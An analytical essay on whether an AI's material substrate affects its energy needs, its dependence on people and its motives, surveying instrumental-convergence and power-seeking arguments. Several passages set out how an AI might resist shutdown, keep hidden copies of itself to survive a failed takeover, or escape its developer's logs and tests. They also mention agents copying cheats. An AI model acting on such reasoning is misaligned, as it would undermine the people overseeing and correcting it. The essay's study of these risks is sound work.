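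The brain's efficiency also may not show that its abilities depend on what it is made of. The brain replaces most of its proteins within weeks, yet people keep memories for decades. Some of what a brain does must therefore survive changes in its material, and natural selection would have favoured that robustness as well as efficiency.

Chirimuuta leaves open how much computing a chemically realistic simulation would take, but we can estimate a rough range. Suppose computers perform half a trillion operations per joule, a plausible round figure for current AI hardware, including cooling and idle time. Bostrom's lowest estimate for emulating a brain, 10^14 operations per second, then requires 200 watts. The top of the range that Sandberg and Bostrom thought most likely, 10^25, requires 20 trillion watts, about six times the world's average electricity use in 2025. Whether anyone could supply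 enough power to run emulated Ana depends almost entirely on how much of the brain's chemistry matters to what the brain does, which neuroscientists have not settled.

### Thagard, and Milinkovic and Aru

In 2022 the philosopher Paul Thagard argued more broadly that substrate independence is false because information processing in the real world depends on energy, and energy depends on material substrates. He admits that the argument isn't strictly deductive and claims only that substrate independence fails in important real cases. Applying the argument to minds, he doubts that anyone could upload a person or that computers will ever deserve the moral status of humans, but he does not conclude that artificial intelligence is impossible.

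Thagard says that one thing "depends" on another when changes in the second cause important changes in the first. In this sense, a flight to Tokyo depends on the price of fuel, although passengers who can pay still get there. Thagard's argument shows that materials differ in how much energy they need for a given piece of thinking. To show that some material can't do the thinking at all, Thagard would need to show that it requires more energy than anyone could supply, which takes numbers like those for emulation.

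Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru called their position "biological computationalism" in a 2025 journal article, and they summarise it in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026). In brains, they write, discrete events such as spikes continually interact with smooth changes in voltage and chemistry. Ion channels, cells and whole circuits affect one another so closely that nobody can separate the program from the machinery, and they conclude that "the algorithm is the substrate". They think the need to save energy explains this arrangement.

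Milinkovic and Aru's claim is about consciousness. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* summarises it as the view that the physical and energetic properties of biological substrates are part of the computations that can support consciousness. Milinkovic and Aru say that if consciousness or mind-like cognition depends on this kind of computation, a machine may need it too, though the machine would not have to be biological. Their account of the brain may well be right even if neither depends on this kind of computation, because a feature that evolved to save energy need not be one that consciousness requires.

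Neither they nor Chirimuuta nor Thagard makes a claim about influence. A digital system without consciousness or anything like human understanding could still win contracts or run a port if it did the work well enough at a price somebody would pay.

### Data centres in units of brains

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, enough to power about 2.8 billion human brains at 20 watts each.

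The same IEA analysis projected 950 TWh for 2030. The agency's later outlook projects 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The world used 28,200 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to another IEA study cited in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The table also counts whole people, at about 100 watts each, because brains only work inside bodies.

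| | Energy in the year | Average power | Brains (20 W) | Whole bodies (100 W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, 2025 | 485 TWh | 55 GW | 2.8 billion | 550 million |
| Data centres, 2030 (projected) | 1,000 TWh | 114 GW | 5.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| All electricity, 2025 | 28,200 TWh | 3,220 GW | 161 billion | 32 billion |

The world's roughly eight billion human brains together use about 165 GW. Data centres already use a third as much, and the IEA projects that they will use about two thirds as much by 2030. Machines' energy use is therefore no longer trivial compared with that of the people whose work they might do.

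Equal energy use doesn't mean that data centres do as much thinking as 2.8 billion people. Much of the centres' electricity goes to email, films, bank records and cooling. The IEA expects AI-focused centres to roughly triple their electricity use by 2030 and to account for about three quarters of the growth in all data centres' use, which implies that they used less than 200 TWh in 2025. Brains also use much of their 20 watts for breathing, balance and sleep.

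Average power is also a poor guide to whether a brain or a machine uses less energy for a given task. A solar-powered pocket calculator can multiply two ten-digit numbers under a desk lamp, while a person with a pencil needs a 20-watt brain for several minutes. Suppose a chatbot uses 0.3 watt-hours to write a short answer. A brain uses that much in 54 seconds, so a person who takes ten minutes to write the same answer uses eleven times as much. But the IEA notes that reasoning and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. At a thousand times as much, the machine would use 300 watt-hours, which is what a brain uses in fifteen hours.

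### Chips, cables and repairs

A person grows from food and heals from most injuries, whereas a data centre needs processors that only a few very expensive factories can make. Other plants join these processors to fast memory chips in a single package. The building also needs transformers, cooling equipment and a grid connection, and the packages are becoming harder to power. The IEA expects a single server rack, the size of a large refrigerator, to have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households by 2027, and the load can swing by more than half its maximum within a second.

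Shortages have appeared at almost every stage. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least until the end of 2027, and orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that renewable projects take one to five years to build and that transmission lines can take three to five times longer. Some American companies are putting gas generators on site, but the IEA calculates that these sites need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre demands.

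These shortages have slowed the expansion without stopping it. The IEA tracked 93 large AI sites whose combined capacity grew from under 2 GW to about 17 GW in two years, and the owners plan to reach about 50 GW. Money has been plentiful so far. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) notes that five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas. But much of this spending depends on borrowing and investors' confidence, so a fall in the stock market could slow construction as much as a lack of turbines.

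The supply chain also gives some people some control over machines. Some technologies for powering AI servers need critical inputs from a few producers, notably in China. According to a headline carried by Asianet Newsable, TSMC and Samsung, two of the largest chip makers, suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers amid new American export rules. A government that can stop chip deliveries can limit what any AI system in another country can do, however capable it is.

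Machines also need people every day. Technicians replace failed parts, electricians maintain substations, and miners and drivers keep the factories supplied. If everyone stopped work, the world's data centres would fail before long, though many farmers would manage without data centres. Machinery that maintained itself would end this dependence on people, but none exists on the scale of the chip industry.

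But a machine that needs people can still have a lot of power over them. A king who can't cook or grow wheat still rules as long as his cooks and farmers don't all refuse to serve him at once. A hospital that schedules its operations with an AI system will pay to keep the system running, and so will the hospital's electricity supplier if it uses the same system. Dependence on people would limit a harmful system only if those who could cut it off noticed the harm, agreed about it and could manage without the system. Even then, shutting it down locally might not stop it if somebody had copied its weights to another country.

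### What is efficiency worth?

In the eighteenth century, British mine owners began to pump out water with steam engines that wasted about 99% of the energy in their coal. The engines replaced horses, which were far more efficient but needed feed. The engines could run on coal, which was cheap at a coal mine.

Both advantages apply to computers. First, an inefficient user of energy can do more than an efficient one if its supply is much larger. Thagard's own history of the brain gives an example, attributing the growth of human brains about 1.5 million years ago to cooking, which let people get more energy from their food. Second, computers can run on wind, uranium and natural gas, none of which can feed a person, though a few bacteria live on natural gas. The world already generates about four times as much electrical power as all human bodies use.

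Electricity is a small part of what data centres cost. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 485 TWh they used in 2025 would have cost about $39 billion, while investment in them that year was $565 billion. If the price of electricity doubled, most owners would probably keep their machines running. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy for a human brain costs $14 a year. Employers must pay a lawyer far more than that, so the brain's efficiency gives people very little protection against cheaper competitors.

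Better software also reduces the energy a task requires, without any change of material. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast models improve by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It calculates a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

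Rating models from different years on the same scale lets researchers compare how much computing it took to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. On the same chips, a training run that took 36 gigawatt-hours would take 1 gigawatt-hour two years later. At that rate, software alone would close the 100,000-fold gap between the cluster and the brain in under seven years. Nobody knows whether the trend can continue that long, and a single number for capability is a simplification. Claude models, for instance, do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

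Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

At half a trillion operations per joule, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 56 gigawatt-hours, the energy that roughly 10,000 brains use from birth to the age of thirty. The developer uses this energy only once, however many copies of the model it runs afterwards, whereas every new generation of 10,000 people uses the same amount again. The electricity would cost about $4.5 million, less than many companies spend on an office building.

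People have improved their methods too. Long division is much easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman ones, and people didn't need different brains to discover that. But new methods spread among people as slowly as other knowledge does.

Greater efficiency has not reduced the total energy that machines use. The IEA estimates that improvements in software and hardware have recently cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If both figures hold for the same year, these centres did about fifteen times as much work, counting a harder task as more work. Cheaper tasks attract more customers, and companies use part of the saving to run longer and more demanding tasks.

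Better algorithms still can't free developers from the supply chain, because developers find them largely by running experiments, which need chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company short of memory chips may therefore be slower to discover methods that need fewer of them, though it can copy any that its rivals publish.

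## Would a capable agent seek power whatever it is made of?

Shortages of chips and turbines limit how much power machines could gain, but they don't settle whether a machine would try to gain power. The usual argument that it would is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would want the same means. In one of his pioneering papers on the subject, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) warned that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its builders designed it very carefully.

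*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explains why. Suppose the robot's only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It can't win games while it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, and nothing in its goal counts against hurting the person who reaches for the plug. Money would pay for chess tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks. It would resist anyone who tried to make it play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. It would also have reason to avoid waste and to redesign itself to play better. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that an agent will act on them unless its goals contradict them.

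*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalised the argument. Bostrom argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These include staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring technology and resources. Bostrom thinks "drive" is a misleading word for this. Most people have no urge to file a tax return, but they file one because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want.

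An agent with a modest goal may still have reasons to seek power. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to count them again and again, becoming slightly more certain that there are 32. Bostrom adds that it would do this only if it didn't have to give up anything it cared about. Expansion may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to expand or whose rivals already hold the available resources.

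A human who cared only about chess would have the same reasons as the robot to seek power. A program that cared only about other programs would still have reason to take an interest in the physical world. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares such a program to humans, who have no inborn interest in what lies a hundred metres underground but dig enormous mines because they want things made of metal.

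What an agent is made of does affect what it must do to preserve itself. A chess master who wants to keep winning has to keep one body alive. Bostrom points out that a software agent can copy itself or switch bodies, so it has to preserve its goal rather than any particular computer. It might let someone unplug it if another copy were running elsewhere, but resist strongly if someone tried to edit every copy. Omohundro expects copies to protect themselves anyway, because each would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. This seems less likely for exact copies, which would at least start out equally committed.

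### Cheap lunches

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expressed the argument mathematically. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and at each step an agent divides its resources among them and takes an action in each. The agent scores how each region ends up and chooses the plan with the highest total. A "cheap lunch" is a plan in one region that returns everything it uses and yields something extra, as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them.

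Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from the region. If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes them. An agent that cares a little about the region still takes the resources whenever U > u + Δu, where u is the best total it could reach elsewhere without them, U is a total it could reach elsewhere with them, and Δu is the most that the state of the region could change its score.

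Their example is a universe of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn any digit to gain one unit of energy, which permanently replaces the digit with an X, and can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. Suppose there are only two regions. People live in the first, which is 0110, and like it that way. The second is 0000 and has a weight of 3.

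| Weight on the people's region | People's region afterwards | Other region afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 1 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 5 | 1111 | XXX1 |

An agent that cares too little about the people's region burns all of it, and one that cares a lot fills it with 1s, so the people lose 0110 in both cases.

Some writers reply that cooperation is also a useful means, so intelligent agents would trade with people rather than rob them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree, provided that trade yields more than force. They think that assumption is reasonable only while machines are not much more powerful than the human race as a whole.

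They also list the model's limits. The agent is more or less omniscient, and it stands outside its environment, so even its death is awkward to represent. The second limit matters more here. The agent in the model is not made of anything, so the theorems can't show that material makes no difference to an agent's behaviour.

### Three towns and a siding

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a different kind of theorem, about keeping options open. The philosopher David Thorstad explains and criticises it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

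A small example shows how the theorem works. A driverless train comes to a fork. One track leads to a siding where the train will shut down permanently. The other leads to a junction from which it can go to any one of three towns, where it will then stay. The train's reward depends only on where it ends up. Suppose we draw rewards for the siding and the three towns independently from the same distribution. Each of the four places is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie beyond the junction, so moving to the junction is best with probability 3/4. With n towns, the probability is n/(n + 1).

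Turner and colleagues don't need random draws. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to a town in 18 of them and to the siding in 6. More generally, they show that if the options beyond one action include a relabelled copy of the options beyond another, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the action with more options.

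They also define power mathematically, as an agent's average ability to do well from a given state onwards:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V* is the best total the agent could collect from there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the value of a reward on the next step relative to the same reward now, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the siding has a power of 1/2, the average value of one reward, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three rewards.

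An agent's material can affect how many options it has, though nothing in the example so far involves material. Suppose the train's driver is a program that can put a copy of itself in every town and wants the highest total reward for all its copies. The siding is now best only if its reward exceeds the sum of the towns' rewards. If the siding's reward is x, between 0 and 1, the chance that three towns' rewards add up to less than x is x³/6. Averaging over x gives a probability of 1/24 that the siding is best, so the junction is best with probability 23/24.

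| Towns beyond the junction | Junction is best for a driver that can be in one town | Junction is best for a driver with a copy in every town |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% |
| 4 | 80% | 99% |

As with emulated Ana, the gain disappears if the driver cares only about where it ends up *itself*.

Digital storage can also make shutdown less bad for an agent. The siding is a dead end in the model, as death is for a person. But a program that expected its owners to save it and restart it later would lose only time there, so it would have much less reason to avoid the siding. If it expected them to delete or retrain it instead, it would have as much reason to avoid the siding as before.

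### Random goals and trained systems

Thorstad thinks people confuse three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent will therefore pursue power, and that it will pursue so much power that its success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but concern for other people and the rule of law would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it. Even among people who would rob a bank, very few want to rule the world.

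*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) applies this to Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat people badly. But the agent's weights are an input to the model, and Thorstad sees no reason why designers wouldn't give the human region a large one. The agent would then move resources into that region. This answers the case where the agent burns the region, but not the case where 0110 becomes 1111. Designers also have to get the agent to value the region roughly as its inhabitants do, which is harder than choosing a large weight.

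Thorstad objects to how Turner and colleagues count options. Suppose the railway replaces the siding with a depot of nine comfortable rooms, which the train can never leave once it enters. Nine of the twelve places where the train could end up are now in the depot, so the probability that the junction is best is only 1/4. If the argument about options is sound, we could make AI systems safe by building them a large enough depot. If a sensible train would treat the nine rooms as practically one place, then we can't predict what it would do by counting places, and we had no reason to trust the count of towns either.

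This is a very good objection to the counting, and I don't see how to answer it without saying something about what the agent values.

 The advantage of copying in the table above survives it, because that comes from adding rewards together and not from counting places.

The table is still based on random goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Most ways of assigning values to helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her favour a crime, but it is hardly luck when a decent person helps her, because upbringing and moral understanding rule out most of the alternatives. Carlsmith reports that the philosopher Ben Garfinkel makes the same point about cars. Most arrangements of car parts don't form a working car, but this is no reason to expect that a particular car won't start.

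Selection can make refusal much less common, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose developers make 100 systems with random goals, and 75 of them would refuse to go to the siding when told to. If tests catch 90% of those 75, about 23% of the systems that pass would still refuse. If tests catch 99%, about 3% would. But the tests may not resemble the situations a system meets later. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Training can also make refusal more likely, since a system rewarded for making money over a year will probably learn to keep its options open.

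Thorstad expects more capable models to make fewer such mistakes, because they understand what people mean. As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But what a model says it would do is weak evidence of what it would actually do. For instance, some of Vaid's agents copied cheats that the same model had rejected as a reviewer.

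Turner and Prasad Tadepalli conjectured in 2022 that large-scale training would produce power-seeking for most rewards that developers might use. Thorstad correctly replies that this goes well beyond what they proved. Proofs about ideal agents can't show whether the conjecture holds, because that depends on training.

### A taxi fare and the presidency

Even an agent that seeks power need not seek the kind that threatens people. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish control over resources that matter to humanity, such as a president has, from goal-robust power, which is being in a good position to reach one's own goal whatever happens. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi, that person has more goal-robust power, because the bus might break down.

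Levinstein and Rushing argue that capable agents would converge on goal-robust power. Whether that power requires controlling resources depends on the goal. Most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would refuse to be president, and the job would get in the way of anyone who wanted to play professional baseball. An AI that wanted to calculate the digits of π might want chips but prefer a healthy economy that makes and improves them to owning the factories. It might even decide that the safest plan was to fill the galaxy with hardy microbes that calculate π, choosing living material over silicon.

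An agent's best plan also depends on what it starts with, which depends partly on what it is made of. A program with no body might want people around to trade with, since they can do physical work for it, and its need for electricity and the internet could make a takeover harder. But it might also see people as a threat to its survival, or need large amounts of something they need too. Levinstein and Rushing conclude that we should be neither very confident nor very dismissive. Their personal estimate of the probability that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence is 25%.

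The claims that survive these criticisms are narrower than Omohundro's list. The philosopher Gallow studied agents with randomly selected desires, and Thorstad summarises the result as a bias towards keeping options open, keeping one's current desires and leaving less to chance. Gallow adds that disempowering humans might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to deal with. An agent with long-term goals still has some reason to avoid being switched off before it achieves them, but the strength of that reason relative to its other concerns depends on the agent.

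### Motive and chance of success

Carlsmith has since written that some earlier work, including the 2021 report, left instrumental convergence too vague. In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith sets out the conditions more fully. The system must make plans, act on them consistently and consider seizing power as an option. It must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain the power and use it. A program with ten minutes to finish a coding task, for example, would gain nothing from stealing a data centre. The system must also judge seizing power to be better, all things considered, than its best alternative.

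Carlsmith's factors for that last comparison fit into a rough formula. An agent has reason to make the attempt if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

where p is its chance of success, A is how much it values what it would gain, I is how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, F is how bad failure would be, and S is how satisfied it would be with the best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million and go on the run, with an even chance of getting caught or failing. Suppose that for her A is 10, I is 3, F is 20 and S is 4. At even odds the left side is −6.5, so she goes on doing her job. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 89%.

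A better chance of success is enough to make her a thief, even if her character stays the same. Digital hardware makes the most difference here. Speed and numerous copies could raise p, the chance of success, and a hidden copy that survived a failed attempt would reduce F, the loss from failure. If F fell from 20 to 2, the attempt would be worthwhile at any chance above 67%.

But the same hardware also helps the people in charge. A developer can offer a program the same fake opportunity to steal a thousand times and wipe its memory after each one, which a company can't do with an employee. The developer can also log everything the program does and restore an earlier version. These measures lower p, so the program's chances depend mostly on whether it can get a copy onto computers that its developer doesn't control.

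Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on p being close to 1. If a system could take over the world easily and in many ways, F would hardly matter, and the system could probably find a route that didn't involve anything it disliked. Even a slight preference for being in charge would then be enough to motivate a takeover. If success were less likely, the system's other motives would matter too. For example, someone who wants to spend the week with family and also wants to be sure of having one paperclip will not leave home for a month to conquer the world just to secure the paperclip.

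The values of A, I and S come mostly from training, so a digital agent doesn't get its motives from silicon. But a developer can alter a program's motives far more directly than a parent can alter a child's, which may make them better or worse. Carlsmith recommends both shaping an agent's motives and limiting its opportunities, as societies do when they teach children not to steal and also lock the shops. Limiting opportunities alone is particularly dangerous. A system that behaves well only because misbehaving would fail will stop behaving well when copying or speed raises its chances, and its earlier record will give no warning.

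### Dogs, wolves and programs

The engineer Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, doubts an earlier step in the argument, that AI systems will have goals of their own to seek power for. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) argues that people expect such goals because every intelligent thing they know came from evolution. An animal that failed to keep itself alive left no descendants, so all animal abilities developed to serve survival and reproduction. Developers instead adjust a model's weights to make it better at tasks such as predicting text and answering questions, and they do not select for the model's own continued existence.

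Drexler concludes that AI systems by default apply intelligence when somebody asks them to, and compares them to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasant. One application may use dozens of models that each run only briefly, so there may be no lasting individual to preserve. Drexler accepts that instrumental convergence follows if a system really acts on final goals. Drexler also accepts that models can pick up human ambitions from their training text, but thinks developers can correct such habits more easily than a basic drive.

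The chess robot has no survival drive either, so Drexler's argument doesn't refute Omohundro's unless the robot also lacks a goal that it acts on by itself. Whether AI systems will have such goals depends on what people build. Drexler suggests dividing large projects among planning systems, human decision-makers and systems that carry out limited tasks. Carlsmith expects companies to want systems that can run a business or manage a pension for years, and Levinstein and Rushing also see strong economic pressure to build systems that pursue goals well. Drexler says it is enough to show that safe designs exist, since the opposing argument is about all sufficiently capable AI. That refutes the claim that power-seeking is inevitable, but it doesn't show that people will choose the safe designs if others make more money.

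Drexler writes that AI has a "different substrate of selection", meaning that a different process shapes it, not that it is made of a different material. Dogs and wolves are made of the same material, but breeding made dogs much easier to live with. If engineers let programs compete for computers over many generations and deleted the losers, the programs might become as intent on survival as wolves, even though they run on silicon.

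What an agent is made of still affects how it could have come to exist. A wolf that does nothing starves, and nobody can store it and restart it, so no process could have produced wolves that were indifferent to eating. A program can sit on a disk for ten years without doing anything to preserve itself, because its owners look after the disk. Digital storage therefore allows, but doesn't require, people to build intelligent systems with no interest in their own survival.

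## Must a system be alive to have aims of its own?

Some biologists and philosophers think that only something that has to act to go on existing can have goals of its own. A wolf meets this condition because it must eat to stay alive. A program can sit on a disk for ten years and still exist, so in their view it has only the goals that people give it.

The idea that living things have aims of their own and artifacts don't goes back at least to Aristotle. An oak by its nature grows, feeds itself and produces other oaks, so these ends are its own. A bed is for sleeping on only because a carpenter made it and people use it that way, and nothing about wood requires it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) likens an AI system's objectives to the bed's function, because the aim of serving customers is not part of the nature of silicon or algorithms.

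The word "own" can wrongly suggest that a system chose its aims. A fox didn't choose its taste for rabbits, just as a chess program didn't choose to play chess. The biological point is that rabbits are good for the fox itself. The fox starves if it stops hunting, whereas the program can lose every game without being harmed.

### Cells and candle flames

In 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "production". An autopoietic system continually makes its own parts, including its boundary.

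A living cell is the standard example, and *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how it works. The cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The proteins work only when folded into the right shapes, which requires the right conditions inside the cell. The membrane maintains those conditions by letting nutrients in and waste out, and it consists of fats and proteins the cell has made. If any of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars, while other factories make its robots and roof.

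A candle flame is a harder case because its heat melts the wax that feeds it, so in a sense it keeps itself going. But a flame can't do anabout a shortage of wax, whereas a bacterium that senses less sugar around it tumbles and swims off in a new direction. The philosopher Mark Bickhard drew this distinction, and people who tie agency to life usually say agency begins somewhere between the flame and the bacterium.

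### Jaeger's argument

Johannes Jaeger, of the University of Vienna's philosophy department, uses a strict definition of agency. In his view, an agent can set and pursue its own goals because it manufactures itself. Its basic goal is to keep manufacturing itself, and it must also be able to start actions that suit its surroundings. Neither the goal nor the actions require thought, so a bacterium is an agent. A self-driving car is not, because it acts on behalf of the people who built it or use it.

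Jaeger argues from three differences between organisms and algorithms. One is that organisms manufacture themselves, so they have a goal that nobody gave them, while an algorithm gets its instructions, data and objectives from outside. Even a language model that nobody programmed in detail gets its objective from outside, since somebody set it the task of finding patterns in text.

This part of the argument is sound if we accept Jaeger's definition, but most of its support comes from that definition. Jaeger concedes in a footnote that some animals sacrifice themselves for relatives and that some people kill themselves. Many human aims, such as finishing a novel, also have little to do with staying alive. Self-manufacture might therefore explain how aims first arose on Earth without being necessary for every later aim. Jaeger's definition is at least specific enough to debate. *A Matter of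 Time* (2026) reports that researchers have reached no consensus on the point at which an organised or goal-directed system becomes an agent.

Jaeger also thinks programs can imitate self-manufacture. The mathematician John von Neumann designed self-reproducing patterns on a grid of simple cells, and later researchers wrote programs that rewrite their own rules. But Jaeger expects any such simulation to fall short of a living system.

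One reason is what Jaeger calls embodiment. In a cell, DNA specifies the enzymes that read and copy DNA, so the "software" makes the "hardware" that runs it. The last step, protein folding, isn't written in the DNA and depends on the physical conditions in the cell. (Milinkovic and Aru make a similar claim about brains.) Computer designers keep software and hardware as separate as they can, so that one machine can run any program. An algorithm can then affect the physical world only by influencing its users or through motors and other devices that somebody has attached to the computer.

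The remaining difference, according to Jaeger, is that algorithms work in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a small world, where every problem is well defined, like a chess problem with a starting position, a target and a list of legal moves. Organisms live in a large world, where they must first work out what the problem is. They can't do this by searching through everything that might be relevant, because to limit the search they would already have to know what was relevant. Evolution solved this problem for bacteria by giving them ways to tell food from poison. Jaeger argues that nothing is relevant to an algorithm because nothing is at stake for it.

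Jaeger concludes that algorithms can reason, solve problems and learn in some ways, but can't handle ambiguity, use common sense, set their own goals or find new ways to represent what they know. General intelligence requires all of these abilities, so Jaeger thinks it is extremely unlikely to come from current methods and more likely to emerge from a biological laboratory.

Unlike the definition, this conclusion makes predictions about behaviour, and several have turned out badly. Jaeger wrote that "there are no double-entendres in a purely syntactic construct". Yet *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which also denies that language models are autonomous agents, reports that they can explain jokes, hold conversations that people can't tell from human ones and pass common-sense tests designed to be hard for them. Its 2025 revision could still point to ARC-AGI-3, a set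 of games that come without instructions, so that players have to work out the aim for themselves. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on it with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

Mathematical successes such as the Navier–Stokes proof don't count against Jaeger, who expected algorithms to do well at long proofs. Language models may well be able to pick out what is relevant only because they learned from text by people, to whom things did matter, but they can still use this second-hand common sense.

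### Agency without much intelligence

Jaeger finds the biological account of agency reassuring. Ali Hossaini, of King's College London, accepts much the same account but draws a more worrying conclusion. In *Modelling the Threat from AI* (*Organisms*, 2025), Hossaini argues that people should worry less about superintelligence and more about simple machines that behave like living things. Hossaini had discussed the same question with several biologists in *Future Threats* (De Angelis, Hossaini and colleagues, 2019).

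Hossaini uses the biologist Stuart Kauffman's definition of an agent as something that produces the substances it needs to keep itself going, can reproduce, and captures energy from its environment to do both. The definition doesn't require intelligence, and bacteria evolved billions of years before anything intelligent did. So a machine could become an agent in this sense without being intelligent, and one that built its own replacements could spread like an invasive species. Hossaini calls such machines "biodigital agents".

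Hossaini cites studies of bees and a slime mould as evidence that simple systems can do difficult things. Bees solve counting tasks by flying past the objects in particular ways, and the slime mould solved a hard mathematical problem by changing shape in response to light. In another experiment, a crude robot with a small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects.

These studies support the claim that complex behaviour needs little intelligence, but they don't show that it needs a metabolism. Digital models of the bees and the slime mould solved the same problems without one. Smallpox, one of Hossaini's own examples of harm without intelligence, raises another difficulty. Hossaini says viruses are not alive because they can't process energy outside a host's cells. The smallpox virus therefore doesn't meet the definition of an agent, but it killed hundreds of millions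 of people in the twentieth century alone.

Hossaini proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from taking energy directly from their environment, along with plans for containing outbreaks like those for epidemics. The proposals also include energy audits of digital systems and a search for unexplained patterns in the flow of energy and data through the internet. These ideas are attractive because inspectors can measure energy but not motives. But the rule on energy would cover a solar-powered weather buoy and miss a program that bought its electricity. Audits would also have to be detailed, because a program running on a thousand servers that each drew 10 kilowatts would use only about 0.02% of the electricity that data centres used in 2025. The servers' owner might notice that, but it would not show up in global figures.

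### Noise and desire

Alex Kiefer, a philosopher at Monash University, ties motives to hardware for a different reason. In *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025), he argues that living things draw their motivation from the random variation in their own material, and that digital computers suppress this kind of variation.

Kiefer starts from theories that explain motivation by entropy, a measure of how uncertain or varied something is. According to one of them, agents prefer situations of high "empowerment". Its formula is

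I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about what state the agent will end up in, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the agent did. Suppose a woman in a room with four doors is equally likely to choose any of them.

| What is behind the doors | Uncertainty about where she ends up | Uncertainty once we know which door she chose | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
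| Four different rooms | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| The same corridor | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four rooms that somebody reshuffles at random after she chooses | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

An agent has the most empowerment when it could end up in many places and its choice determines which one. Empowerment is very close to power, understood as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and a programmer can instruct a digital agent to maximise it. Kiefer reports that simulated agents with motives of this kind explore and seem to pursue goals.

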